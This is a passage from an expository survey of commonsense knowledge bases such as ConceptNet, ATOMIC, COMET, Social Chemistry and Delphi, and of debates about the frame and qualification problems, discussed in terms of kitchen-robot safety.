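Ψ(Q) = Σᵢ [ αᵢ‖qᵢ − q̂ᵢ‖² + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² ]

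Here q̂ᵢ is the original position of word i, derived from text, qᵢ is its new position, and j runs over the words linked to i in ConceptNet. The first term penalises moving a word far from its original position. The second pulls linked words together, with a strength βᵢⱼ that depends on the weight of the edge between them. The coefficient αᵢ sets how strongly word i is held to its original position, and is zero for a word that had none.

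The resulting embeddings, called ConceptNet Numberbatch, scored 56.1% on a set of SAT-style analogy questions, equal to the best previous system and slightly below the average human test-taker. But the formula has no term for the kind of relation. It moves the vector for "knife" towards the vector for "kitchen" because the two words are linked, and the embeddings no longer explicitly record that knives are found in kitchens.

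### The last release

The latest release on record is version 5.8, from 20 May 2020. Gilbane's *Luminoso announces enhancements to open data semantic network* (2020) reports that ConceptNet's API, the interface through which other programs use it, was receiving more than 500,000 queries a day from over 1,000 internet addresses. Eleven months later, Speer (2021), in *ConceptNet blog*, announced that she was leaving Luminoso, the text-analysis company that had led ConceptNet's development. She could no longer update that copy of the site, but said ConceptNet would continue and gave the address of a new blog, so a later release is possible, though none is widely known.

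It's unclear how well the public service still runs. In 2026 a web index held pages from the site, labelled as version 5.8, which is indirect evidence that it was still running but doesn't show that it was reliable enough for a robot. Developers can avoid that risk by running a private copy, and ConceptNet's documentation explains how to download the data and set one up. ConceptNet's *An open, multilingual knowledge graph* gives the licence as Creative Commons BY-SA 4.0, which permits reuse with attribution, provided that people share any adapted version on the same terms.

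### Extracting common sense from text

Volunteers get bored and make jokes, so other researchers have tried to extract common sense from text that people write for other reasons. Usually, software collects a very large number of candidate statements, scores each one to remove errors, and then merges different wordings of the same idea. This is difficult because writers leave out the obvious, so they are more likely to mention a green banana than a yellow one.

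Three well-known projects of this type came from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany. WebChild, which Niket Tandon and colleagues introduced in 2014, collected pairs of nouns and adjectives from web text. It then inferred the sense of each word and the relation between them, such as shape, taste or the emotion a thing evokes. It did this by starting from reliable examples and spreading their labels to similar candidates across a network. WebChild avoids some of ConceptNet's ambiguity because it uses WordNet's numbered word senses.

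Version 2.0 added comparisons, parts and activities. NYU's *Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, a catalogue of such resources, reproduces its entry for "mountain". Most of the entry is sensible, including that a mountain is large, that it is higher than a hill and that people climb it. But the entry also lists "page" and "wood" among the substances a mountain is made of, and describes mountains as both safe and risky. Each adjective is true of some mountains, but the entry lacks the information a climber would need about which are safe and which are risky.

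Quasimodo, which Julien Romero and colleagues published in 2019, drew on the questions people ask, because people rarely state the obvious but do ask about it. Someone who types "why do cats purr" into a search engine assumes that cats purr. Quasimodo collected such questions from search-engine suggestions and question-and-answer forums and turned them into statements. It checked these against other sources, including Wikipedia, books and photo tags, and a trained classifier combined the evidence into a score. It then grouped statements that said the same thing in different words. The method's weakness is that people also ask questions that take stereotypes and misconceptions for granted.

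Ascent, by Tuan-Phong Nguyen and colleagues (2021), tried to recover some of the context that plain triples lose. For each of about 10,000 concepts, it collected web pages through a search engine, filtered out irrelevant ones, and parsed the sentences. It could attach details called facets to a triple, such as a time, place, cause or purpose. For example, a statement that people keep milk in the fridge to stop it going off could retain both the place and the reason. Ascent also distinguished a concept's narrower kinds and its parts, and then grouped near-duplicates. Facets are still text, however, so a program has to interpret them before it can tell whether a condition holds in a particular kitchen.

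Another project at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics scores statements on more than whether they are true. It gives the ConceptNet statement that a knife can cut food four scores, for how plausible, typical, remarkable and salient it is. A typical statement holds for most knives, a remarkable one sets knives apart from related things, and a salient one is what comes to people's minds. The system sets these scores by considering the statement alongside others about similar objects, such as butter knives and cleavers. None of the four is quite the right measure for preventing accidents, though. For example, it is not typical for a cat to be inside a microwave, and few people would think of it.

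### Sentences and mergers

GenericsKB stores sentences instead of triples. Sumithra Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released it in 2020 with about 3.4 million naturally occurring English sentences that make general claims, such as "Dogs bark". They filtered the sentences from much larger collections of text, gave each one a topic and a quality score, and often included the sentences around it. Keeping the original wording preserves qualifications such as "usually" or "when wet", and language models can take the sentences as input. A reasoning program like Cyc's would have to translate them first.

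The Commonsense Knowledge Graph, or CSKG, instead merges seven existing resources, including ConceptNet, WordNet and ATOMIC, a collection about everyday events. It puts them all into one format and links nodes that refer to the same thing. A program can then move from a word's definition to its uses and on to a typical event, regardless of which project supplied each fact. Merging improves coverage where the sources differ, but it also carries over their mistakes. Agreement between two sources is little evidence that a fact is correct if one copied from the other, and ConceptNet had already imported statements from WordNet.

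The table compares the main general-purpose bases. Its entry for WebChild 2.0 and the larger of its two sizes for CSKG come from NYU. The smaller size comes from the version that CSKG's developers published in 2021.

| Base | Method | Size and version | Form of statement | Access | Latest known release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Staff write by hand | About 24.5 million assertions (2017) | Formal logic | Proprietary | 6.1, November 2017 |
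| ConceptNet | Volunteers, games, dictionaries | 8 million nodes, 21 million edges (5.5) | Weighted triples of words and phrases | Open, CC BY-SA 4.0 | 5.8, May 2020 |
| WebChild | Web text | 2 million concepts, 18 million assertions (2.0) | Triples with word senses | Free download | 2.0, 2017 |
| Quasimodo | Search queries and forums | About 2.3 million statements (2019) | Scored triples | Free download | 2019, with later data files |
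| Ascent | Web pages | Nearly 9 million assertions (2021) | Triples with facets | Free download | Ascent++, a successor with about 2 million assertions |
| GenericsKB | Filtered text collections | About 3.4 million sentences (2020) | Scored English sentences | Free download | 2020 |
| CSKG | Merger of seven resources | 4.7 million nodes and 17.2 million edges, or 2.2 million and 6 million (2021) | Triples | Free download | 2021 |

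The sizes are hard to compare, since one Cyc axiom can express as much as many triples, and one GenericsKB sentence may contain several facts. Liu and Singh gave the same warning in 2004, when Cyc and ConceptNet each had about 1.6 million statements. They also quoted a guess by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that common sense consists of 30 to 60 million things. Even if that guess is right, a base with 60 million statements might contain the wrong ones.

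### Language models as authors

Most of these projects stopped growing around the time large language models became good enough to write such statements. NYU's catalogue already includes ATOMIC10x, a version of ATOMIC produced with GPT-3. The largest recent example is GPTKB, which Yujia Hu and colleagues, including Nguyen from the Ascent project, presented in 2025. They asked a small version of GPT-4o for facts about one subject, then for facts about the things named in its answers, and so on, until they had more than 100 million triples. Most of the triples are about people, places and works rather than everyday life, so GPTKB is closer to an encyclopedia than to ConceptNet.

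Anyone who mined the web for common sense today would partly be collecting text that language models had written about everyday life. Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has 'polluted the data'* reports that Speer stopped updating wordfreq, her database of how often people use different words, because of such text. The decision did not concern ConceptNet, although version 5.5 uses part of wordfreq to split phrases into words.

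Some recent projects still rely on people and the older collections. *ConceptBot*, from 2025, uses ConceptNet to help a robot plan. For Wu and colleagues' kitchen knowledge base, people checked rules drafted by a language model and added others by hand. Generated statements may add little to what the model already learned, but writing them down lets a person check each one before a robot acts on it. This is feasible for a hundred kitchen rules but not for GPTKB's 100 million triples.

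## Collections of everyday events, social norms and moral judgements

Most of the statements in Cyc and ConceptNet concern objects, categories and words. A robot with all of those facts about vacuum cleaners could still vacuum at three in the morning, because it lacks the fact that the noise will wake people and annoy them. Since 2018, researchers, many of them at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, have built collections about events, reactions and social rules. Of all the commonsense collections, these come closest to specifying what a machine should do.

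### ATOMIC's if-then relations

ATOMIC contains 877,108 triples about what tends to come before and after an everyday event. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) started with about 24,000 event phrases from stories, books and lists of idioms. They replaced the people in each phrase with placeholders, so that "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment" covers anyone complimenting anyone. When a phrase referred to people more than once, they had workers mark which references were to the same person, because breaking your own arm has very different consequences from breaking somebody else's.

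Nine relations link each event to its likely causes, effects and impressions. In the relation names, x stands for PersonX and o for anyone else involved. The table shows the examples Sap and colleagues give for two events, and a blank means they give none.

| Relation | What it records | PersonX pays PersonY a compliment | PersonX makes PersonY's coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| xIntent | why X did it | to be nice | to be helpful |
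| xNeed | what X had to do first | | put the coffee in the filter |
| xAttr | how X comes across | flattering, caring | helpful, deferential |
| xReact | how X feels | good | |
| xWant | what X wants to do next | chat with Y | add cream and sugar |
| xEffect | what happens to X | | gets thanked |
| oReact | how others feel | flattered | appreciative, grateful |
| oWant | what others want to do next | compliment X back | |
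| oEffect | what happens to others | Y smiles | |

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, wrote ATOMIC's entries. Up to three workers answered each question about an event in their own words, and each could give up to four answers. ATOMIC keeps different answers to the same question, so it includes both brewing coffee and buying it as things someone may have needed to do before drinking it. Other workers accepted about 86% of the entries in a sample that Sap and colleagues showed them.

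Very little of this was in the older bases. Only a quarter of ATOMIC's events appear in ConceptNet, and 0.42% appear in OpenCyc.

A planner could look up an action in ATOMIC's triples to check how other people will probably feel about it, which would help with the vacuum cleaner. But ATOMIC predicts reactions without ranking them. Its entry for "PersonX calls the police" lists others feeling worried, PersonX starting to panic, and PersonX being seen as responsible. A robot that avoided every action that worries people would never call the police, so it also needs a rule for when worrying people is justified.

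### What ATOMIC 2020 added

The original ATOMIC contains little about physical objects. *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) expanded it to 1.33 million triples and 23 relations. Nine of the relations are social, seven concern physical things, and seven concern the order and causes of events.

The biggest addition is ObjectUse, with 165,590 triples. Workers named objects that an event requires and said what people use them for. In a separate round, they suggested unusual but feasible uses, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat. Feasibility alone is too weak a test for a robot, because a feasible use can still cause harm.

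HinderedBy, with 106,658 triples, records what might get in the way of an event, such as a cat allergy when someone wants to adopt a cat. Planners need this knowledge because they have to anticipate what could stop an action from working, which is an everyday form of McCarthy's qualification problem. But most of these hindrances explain why someone fails to do what they want to do, not why an action is dangerous. For example, leaving a toddler beside a full bath is dangerous even though the bath doesn't prevent anyone from doing it.

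Hwang and colleagues also included about 172,000 of ConceptNet's 3.4 million English triples. They excluded synonyms, categories, vague associations and anything with a weight of 0.5 or less, on the grounds that language models can easily recover most of the dictionary-like material from text. They believed no hand-built collection will ever cover every situation that arises for a machine, so they proposed judging a knowledge base by how well a language model can learn from it.

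### COMET, a model that writes new triples

The model they had in mind was COMET, which Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, had introduced a year earlier. They took GPT, an early language model from OpenAI that had already learned from a large amount of text, and trained it further on triples from ATOMIC or ConceptNet. The model receives the first two parts of a triple, such as "PersonX goes to the mall" and xIntent, and has to produce the third, "to buy clothes". Training adjusts the model's weights to make this quantity small:

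L = − Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the words in the third part of the triple, and P is the probability that the model assigns to each correct word given everything before it. L is small when the model assigns high probability to the words the crowdworker wrote. Once COMET is trained, anyone can type in an event that no worker considered and get an answer, so it doesn't have missing entries as a list does.

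COMET can still be wrong. Bosselut and colleagues tested it on 100 events that were not in its training data, with five workers judging each answer. When the model gave only its best answer to each question, the workers judged 77.5% of the answers plausible, compared with 86% for ATOMIC's human-written entries. When it gave ten answers to each question, the figure fell to about 56%.

The results behind the average also varied widely between relations. COMET's best answer was plausible 92% of the time for how PersonX feels, but only 53% for what happens to PersonX and 61% for what happens to other people. A robot would most need to get the last two right to foresee an injury.

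Hwang and colleagues repeated the experiment by training a newer model, BART, on ATOMIC 2020. Workers accepted 84.5% of BART's answers and 73% of GPT-3's. GPT-3 had about 430 times as many parameters but saw only a few examples in its prompt. It was the largest language model available in 2020, but the result doesn't show how a current model would compare.

Their explanation for the improvement has held up better. They suggest that the model may not learn many new facts from the triples, and may instead learn how to express facts it had already absorbed from text. This fits a result from Bosselut and colleagues, in which COMET scored 12.7 on a measure of word overlap with human answers after training on a tenth of the data, and 14.3 after training on all of it. If most of the knowledge came from the triples, removing 90% of them should have lowered the score more.

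Training COMET makes the knowledge implicit again, so an engineer cannot correct it line by line. But each answer is a short, readable statement, so a person or another program could check it before a robot acts on it.

### ATOMIC-10x, written by GPT-3 and filtered by a critic

West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, removed people from most of the writing. Ordinary knowledge distillation trains a small model to imitate the output probabilities of a large one. In their version the large model writes its knowledge out as text, which people can read, and the small model learns from that. They worked in five steps:

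1. They showed GPT-3 ten events at a time, drawn from a set of 100 good ones, and had it continue the list. This produced 165,000 new events, compared with 6,200 in the part of ATOMIC 2020 that they used for comparison.
2. For each event and each of seven relations, a cheaper version of GPT-3 wrote ten inferences. The prompt put each relation into plain English, as in "For this to happen, X needed to wear running shoes".
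3. They removed duplicates and fragments, which left 6.46 million triples.
4. People marked 10,000 of these as acceptable or not, and the researchers trained a second, much smaller model, the critic, to predict the marks. They then discarded the triples that the critic rated lowest.
5. They trained a new version of COMET on what was left.

They estimated that generating the triples cost about $6,000, and that paying people for the comparable part of ATOMIC 2020 would have cost about $40,000.

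The quality of the collection depends mostly on the critic's filtering. Human raters accepted 78.5% of the unfiltered triples, compared with 86.8% of the human-written ones. The strictest filter left 2.5 million triples, of which the raters accepted 96.4%. They rejected 2.7%, which would be about 68,000 bad statements across the collection. The new COMET produced acceptable answers 87.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for GPT-3, whose output it was trained on.

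The filter is less reassuring when the knowledge is needed for safety. West and colleagues found that it removed illogical triples, such as a man who cannot find his shirt and is therefore wearing a shirt, and triples about odd or implausible events, such as "PersonX has a fire in the bath". A cat in a microwave is also an odd event, but a robot needs to know about strange situations because nobody will have prepared for them. A critic that learns to reject whatever raters find implausible is likely to discard some of the rarest hazards.

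### Collections of norms

ATOMIC can predict that the neighbours will be annoyed, but it contains no rule against annoying them. Norm collections add the judgement.

Maxwell Forbes and colleagues built one of the largest of these collections, described in *Social Chemistry 101* (2020). Its basic unit is the rule of thumb, a short statement of a social or moral expectation that combines an action with a judgement, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". Crowdworkers wrote about 292,000 of these rules in response to 104,000 everyday situations. The situations came from two Reddit forums (one where people confess things and one where they ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute), the advice column Dear Abby, and a set of very short stories.

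Workers also labelled the rules with details such as whether the action is legal and how much cultural pressure people feel about it. These labels are useful because a robot should treat an illegal action differently from a slightly impolite one. The choice of situations is more of a problem, because people write to advice columns about weddings and ungrateful relatives, and seldom about whether to leave a pan handle sticking over the edge of the stove.

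Moral Stories, by Denis Emelin and colleagues (2021), is a collection of seven-sentence stories, each written by a crowdworker around a norm from Social Chemistry. A story gives the norm, the situation, the character's goal, one action that achieves the goal while respecting the norm, one that achieves it while breaking the norm, and a consequence of each action. This format suits a planner unusually well because it pairs an action to avoid with an acceptable way to reach the same goal. The robot with the soup in a metal pot, for example, has to rule out the microwave and find another way to heat the soup.

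ETHICS, a benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2021), has a commonsense-morality section with short scenarios written by crowdworkers and longer ones from Reddit, each labelled acceptable or wrong. The team deliberately left out divisive subjects such as mercy killing, which makes the labels less open to dispute but also makes the test easier.

The Commonsense Norm Bank combines these three with a collection about social prejudice and another that compares pairs of actions. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues assembled it as training data in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), keeping the original workers' judgements unchanged. Many of its 1.67 million examples restate the same opinions. Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules account for 971,620 of the examples, because the same rule can appear with and without its situation and in different wordings. Another 477,514 examples are yes-or-no questions.

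NormBank, by Caleb Ziems and colleagues (2023), ties each norm to a setting, such as a restaurant, and to people's roles, attributes such as age, and conditions such as the country. In a restaurant, for example, it is normal for a waiter to walk into the kitchen but not for a customer. This handles exceptions better than a rule of thumb does, since changing one detail of the scene can change whether a behavior is acceptable. But a robot has to identify the setting and everyone's role before it can find the right norm, which gives it more chances to make a mistake.

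| Collection | Who made the judgements | How it treats disagreement | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | Crowdworkers | Workers estimate how many people would agree; 400 rules have 50 annotators each | 292,000 rules of thumb |
| Moral Stories | Crowdworkers | One action counts as moral and one as immoral | About 12,000 stories |
| ETHICS, commonsense part | Crowdworkers and Reddit users | Leaves out divisive cases | About 21,000 examples from short scenarios in the Norm Bank |
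| Commonsense Norm Bank | The workers behind its source collections | Keeps the source labels | 1.67 million examples |
| NormBank | Crowdworkers | Gives different settings and roles their own entries | About 155,000 norms |

Only a small part of this material shows how people's answers vary. The best of it is a set of 400 Social Chemistry rules, 100 from each of the four sources, with 50 annotators per rule. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses this set to study language models. Its researchers had to ask the dataset's creators for the annotators' gender, age and income, because the public release leaves them out. Users of the public version can see, for example, that 20 of 50 annotators objected to something, but not whether those 20 were mostly older people.

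### Delphi

Delphi is a language model that Jiang and colleagues trained on the Norm Bank to predict moral judgements. They started from Unicorn, an 11-billion-parameter model already trained in commonsense question answering. A user enters an action, with as much context as they like, and Delphi classifies it as positive, neutral or negative and adds a short phrase such as "it's rude". It can also answer yes or no to a statement such as "it's fine to skip work when you're sick".

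Jiang and colleagues were especially pleased with how it responds to small changes of context:

| Action | Added context | Delphi's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Mowing the lawn late at night | none | rude |
| Mowing the lawn late at night | the house is far from any neighbours | okay |
| Throwing a metal ball | none | dangerous |
| Throwing a meatball | none | rude |
| Mixing bleach with ammonia | none | dangerous |
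| Mixing bleach with ammonia | for an experiment | okay |
| Mixing bleach with ammonia | for an experiment, with no goggles on | dangerous |

Delphi's lawn examples are just what a robot mower would need. Its bleach examples are alarming, because mixing bleach and ammonia gives off toxic chloramine gas whatever the reason for doing it, and goggles don't protect the lungs. Delphi seems to have learned that "for an experiment" usually makes an odd action acceptable, which is a fair generalisation about manners but doesn't apply to chemical hazards. A written rule against mixing the two would not have been so easily overridden by that phrase.

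Delphi's judgements matched crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of Norm Bank examples that it had not seen in training, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. The test examples came from the same collections as the training data, including the one that avoids divisive cases, so 92.8% probably overestimates Delphi's accuracy in new situations. Even taken at face value, the figure means about one error in every 14 judgements, which would be a lot for a robot that checked each of its actions this way.

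Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi is inconsistent and picks up pervasive social biases. They had expected bias, since a model trained on crowdworkers' opinions will also learn any prejudices the crowdworkers share, so they added the collection about prejudice to the Norm Bank. It supplied 28,242 examples, fewer than 2% of the total.

The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025. It describes Delphi more narrowly, as a system that predicts the moral judgements of people in the United States, and lists limited cultural awareness among the system's failures. It also tests a hybrid that combines the learned judgements with explicit moral principles. The hybrid partly returns to declarative knowledge, since a person can read a principle and object to it.

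### The objection to learning ethics from a crowd

Zeerak Talat and colleagues responded to Delphi within weeks, in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They point out that the training data pairs descriptions of situations with annotators' judgements, from which the model learns the probability of each judgement given the situation. If the training goes perfectly, the model will give roughly the same answers as a poll of those annotators. Talat and colleagues argue that nobody should expect it to do more than mimic those people, or to acquire the general sense of ethics suggested by a name borrowed from an oracle.

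Better training or more data from the same workers would not correct mistakes that most of them share, because a model that reproduced their judgements perfectly would reproduce those mistakes too. The phrasing makes the problem worse, because "It's wrong" reads as a verdict when an accurate report would be "most of our annotators disapproved".

In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi only models what people think, and that they do not claim people or machines should act on its output. They add that society has not agreed on general moral principles, so scientists who programmed in a set of principles would be imposing their own.

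Jiang and colleagues also appeal to the political philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 looking for shared moral principles by studying many people's judgements of particular cases. They argue that if there are objective moral truths, refining common opinion may lead towards them, and if there are none, the method still shows which moral views people share. Rawls later argued that general principles of justice should correct popular judgements as well as being built from them, and Jiang and colleagues agree that machines will need both the judgements and the principles.

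The appeal to Rawls is weaker than it looks, because his 1951 procedure relied on the considered judgements of what he called competent judges, who were well informed, reasonable and had no personal stake in the case. Crowdworkers typed quick answers for a few cents and were not selected for these qualities.

The descriptive reply is more convincing, but only for some uses. Whether it is rude to run a blender at 5am depends largely on what people think, so a poll is good evidence. A poll is much poorer evidence of whether a practice is unjust or whether two chemicals are safe to mix. The reply also fails when the model's predictions determine what a machine does, because they are then more than descriptions. Other researchers had already used Delphi this way, to steer agents in text games.

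### ProsocialDialog

When a user said something cruel or dangerous, many chatbots either went along with it or changed the subject. Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues (2022) built ProsocialDialog to teach chatbots to object politely and give a reason. It contains about 58,000 conversations, in which GPT-3 typically wrote the unsafe remarks and crowdworkers wrote or corrected the replies. The replies draw on about 160,000 rules of thumb. For example, if someone says they plan to read their sister's diary, the rule might be that it is wrong to invade people's privacy, and the reply would raise this and perhaps ask what is worrying them.

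Kim and colleagues trained two models on the conversations. Canary classifies how much caution a conversation calls for and generates the relevant rules of thumb. Prost generates the replies. In side-by-side comparisons, human judges rated Prost's replies as more prosocial than those of other chatbots of the time. Adding Canary's rules to the prompt of an existing language model also made its replies significantly more prosocial, without further training.

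That second result is direct evidence that stated norms can change what a system produces. It covers the last of the five conditions better than most experiments do, since the language model had to follow the rule it was given. But the experiment tested only the model's replies, and the rule had already been matched to the conversation, whereas a robot holding the diary would first have to recognise that the object was a diary.

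## Arguments about whether stated facts can produce sensible behaviour

A robot that recognised the diary would still have to find the right rule, decide whether it applied and notice anything that overrode it. Theorists have argued since the 1960s about whether a program can do this using written facts.

### One kitchen rule and its exceptions

Suppose a robot's knowledge base states that running a microwave for two minutes heats the soup inside. The soup stays cold unless the power is on, the door is shut and the bowl lets the radiation through. Even if the soup heats, running the microwave can do damage if, for example, there is a metal spoon in the bowl or a cat inside the microwave.

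These conditions have exceptions too. A ban on metal would rule out the wire racks that some manufacturers supply with their microwaves. An exception for those racks needs another exception, because a rack that touches the oven wall can spark. Even 20 yes-or-no conditions can combine in over a million ways, too many for a person to check the rule against each one.

In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy illustrates the qualification problem with the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. People can keep adding requirements until the rule for using a rowboat is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another.

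### Assuming that nothing else is wrong

McCarthy's answer was to let the program jump to a conclusion. The rule becomes "running the microwave heats the soup unless something prevents it", and the program assumes that the only obstacles are those it can derive from the facts it has. He called this circumscription. If P is a property, such as being a hazard in this microwave, and A(P) is everything the base states about P, circumscription adds:

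[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

Here Φ can be any property. The formula means that if Φ satisfies everything the base states about hazards, and everything with property Φ is a hazard, then every hazard has property Φ. Suppose the base states only that a certain spoon is a hazard, and let Φ be "is that spoon". Φ satisfies that statement, and the spoon is a hazard, so the program infers that the spoon is the only hazard.

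Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a statement never removes a conclusion. Circumscription lets a program withdraw a conclusion when it is given new facts. If someone adds that a sealed lid is also a hazard, the program no longer concludes that the spoon is the only hazard.

McCarthy imagines giving someone the old puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. The person proposes a bridge, then a helicopter, and finally objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat. The puzzle doesn't exclude any of these, and nobody could write a version that excluded every such possibility. He argues that probabilities don't help much, because people settle on the normal reading before they have thought of a sea monster, let alone estimated its chances.

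A drawback of this method is that the program assumes there is no problem if its knowledge base contains no information about one. If the base contains nothing about animals, the program will conclude that a microwave with a cat inside is safe to turn on. McCarthy accepts that such a conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account, and he says that he would treat it as a hypothesis if he were crossing a real river.

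A designer could reverse the default, so that the robot treats every action as dangerous until it proves the action safe. It would then do almost nothing, because the list of possible dangers is endless. It is more practical to use the cautious default for heat and blades and the permissive one for folding towels, but somebody has to decide which default suits which action, and that also takes common sense.

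### What an action leaves unchanged

When a robot moves a bowl, the bowl keeps its colour, but in ordinary logic this doesn't follow from a statement about where the bowl ends up. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty, the frame problem, in 1969. The obvious solution is to write a frame axiom for each property that each action leaves unchanged. Murray Shanahan's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Frame Problem*, gives the number as almost M × N for M actions and N properties. Describing a modest kitchen with 100 actions and 500 properties would take nearly 50,000 frame axioms.

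Researchers replaced most of these axioms with a default assumption that a property stays the same unless there is evidence that it changed. This default was surprisingly hard to get right. Suppose a robot turns on a hob, waits, and then lays a towel on it. A program that assumes as few changes as possible can't determine whether the towel burns or the hob turned itself off during the wait. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published the original version of this example in 1987, with a loaded gun in place of the hob. Logicians have since found adequate solutions, and Shanahan calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

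Philosophers, notably Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor, asked more broadly how a machine knows which of its beliefs to reconsider after it acts. In Shanahan's example, a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard and updates the cup's location. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot that updates only what it meant to change still lists the spoon as being in the cupboard. If it then microwaves the cup, it won't apply its rule against microwaving metal, even though that rule is correct and in its knowledge base.

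A system with a large knowledge base would take too long to check every belief after every movement. Fast search doesn't solve this problem. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to realise that those two things are relevant.

The kitchen system built by Wu and colleagues avoids this problem because its knowledge base is small enough to check in full. But a base that small will have gaps, and if they are filled with thousands of new statements, someone must again choose which ones to check.

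### Dreyfus on skill

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought that no set of rules could answer that question. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A fact helps only when it is relevant to the situation.
2. To find the relevant facts, a program has to recognise what kind of situation it is in.
3. It recognises the situation by certain features, so it must first pick out the features that matter.
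4. Which features matter depends on a wider situation, which it also has to recognise.

When a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, which consequence matters depends on its task. A robot making tea can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard can now wipe the shelf underneath. A rule for choosing which consequence to consider needs another rule for when to apply it, and so on. Dreyfus called this a "regress of contexts".

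Dreyfus thought that people escape the regress because their skill does not consist of stored facts. A beginner at the stove follows instructions, while an experienced cook sees that the oil is too hot and moves the pan. Any rule she gives afterwards describes her skill but is not its source.

One reply is that people also overlook things, so a machine could stop searching at some point. Fodor objected that this doesn't explain where it should stop. A better reply is that the regress only shows that written facts aren't enough on their own. A system could use a trained network to recognise the scene and written rules to check the plan. Pilots and surgeons similarly use written checklists because even highly skilled people sometimes make mistakes.

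### Knowing when to use a fact

In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2022) agree with Dreyfus that facts are not enough, although they come from the field he attacked. They point out that researchers have written millions of assertions and formal theories of subjects from liquids to other people's minds without producing a machine that regularly shows common sense.

Brachman and Levesque compare systems built on commonsense knowledge bases to calculators. A user chooses the facts, asks the question and decides what to do with the answer, so the user supplies most of the common sense. Telling someone to use common sense means asking them to act differently, and a person could win a trivia game about obvious facts without being able to act sensibly. They therefore define common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge, gained from experience, to achieve ordinary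 practical goals.

They also think that much of the day is routine, such as brushing teeth or walking the dog, and that people use common sense when something unusual interrupts the routine. People can then quickly find an explanation or a next step, and if that fails, they think harder. A machine would need some way to decide when to interrupt itself, which knowledge to bring in and when to give up.

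They propose a new science that would study all of this together, including how machines could generalise from experience and take advice. Cyc's knowledge would be one part of it. The paper outlines a research programme rather than a design, and much of it consists of open questions.

The historical part of their argument is weaker, because knowledge bases that were simply too small could have failed in the same ways. Their account of interruptions also fits some accidents better than others. A cat in the microwave is plainly unusual, so a robot that used common sense only when something surprised it should catch the problem if it looked inside. The same robot might microwave a metal pot of soup, because a pot on the counter is not unusual. Checking every step seems safer for hazards like that.

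### Why progress was slow

Davis and Marcus, in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), are more optimistic about formal methods. They think researchers had made substantial progress on categories, time, simple actions and the direction in which quantities change. Many other everyday subjects had no good theory, and ordinary scenes turned out to have complicated logic. For example, in *The Godfather*, a film producer finds his horse's head in his bed. To understand the threat, viewers have to work out that whoever ordered this expected the producer to realise what they could do next. Most everyday conclusions are also only plausible, and no theory covered all the ways people reach them.

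Another of their obstacles bears directly on household accidents. This is the long tail, the vast number of situations that each occur very rarely. For example, a robot waiter shouldn't pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach in it, but hardly any text mentions this, and the robot will rarely need to know it.

Some arithmetic shows how this slows progress. Suppose there are a million kinds of situation, and the k-th most common occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/k. Covering the 1,000 most common kinds would handle 52% of what happens, covering 10,000 would handle 68%, and covering 100,000 would handle 84%. Each further 16 percentage points requires covering ten times as many kinds. The distribution is an assumption, but it produces the pattern Davis and Marcus describe, in which quick early results are followed by slower and slower improvement.

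General rules could reduce the number of facts that must be stated separately, since a robot might infer the point about cockroaches from what it knows about hygiene. But using them raises the other obstacle, choosing how general each rule should be. Sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot, but someone must decide whether the same rule covers a finger going through a knitted mitten or a pin going into water. In the kitchen, "never heat an animal" would forbid reheating a chicken leg unless the knowledge base distinguishes live animals from meat, and "never heat a living thing" would forbid warming yeast dough.

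Davis and Marcus add that a little commonsense reasoning may have little value, so funding goes to projects that produce results sooner. But a little is more useful for safety than for understanding films. A rule about metal can prevent a fire as soon as somebody adds it, even if the robot understands nothing else.

### The case for reasoning that people can inspect

The fullest recent defence of stated knowledge comes from Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. They list 16 things that a trustworthy general AI needs. Explanation is first on the list. The others include several kinds of reasoning, a grasp of what other people know, readiness to revise conclusions, openly stated ethical principles, enough speed and very broad knowledge. Their argument runs as follows:

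1. Language models learn to produce plausible text, which is not always correct, and they can't soundly explain how they reached an answer.
2. When mistakes are costly, people need to see the reasoning and where each fact in it came from.
3. A program that reasons from explicit statements can show both.
4. Triples and other simple formats can't express much of what people say, so the statements need a richer logic.
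5. Cyc's specialised modules show that a program can reason quickly enough in such a logic.

In one example, a program has to work out whether a person watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. It has six premises, including that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment and that people smile when they are happy. The program supposes that the parent is not smiling and combines the premises one pair at a time until it reaches a contradiction, so it concludes that the parent is smiling. Anyone who doubts the answer can find the premise they disagree with.

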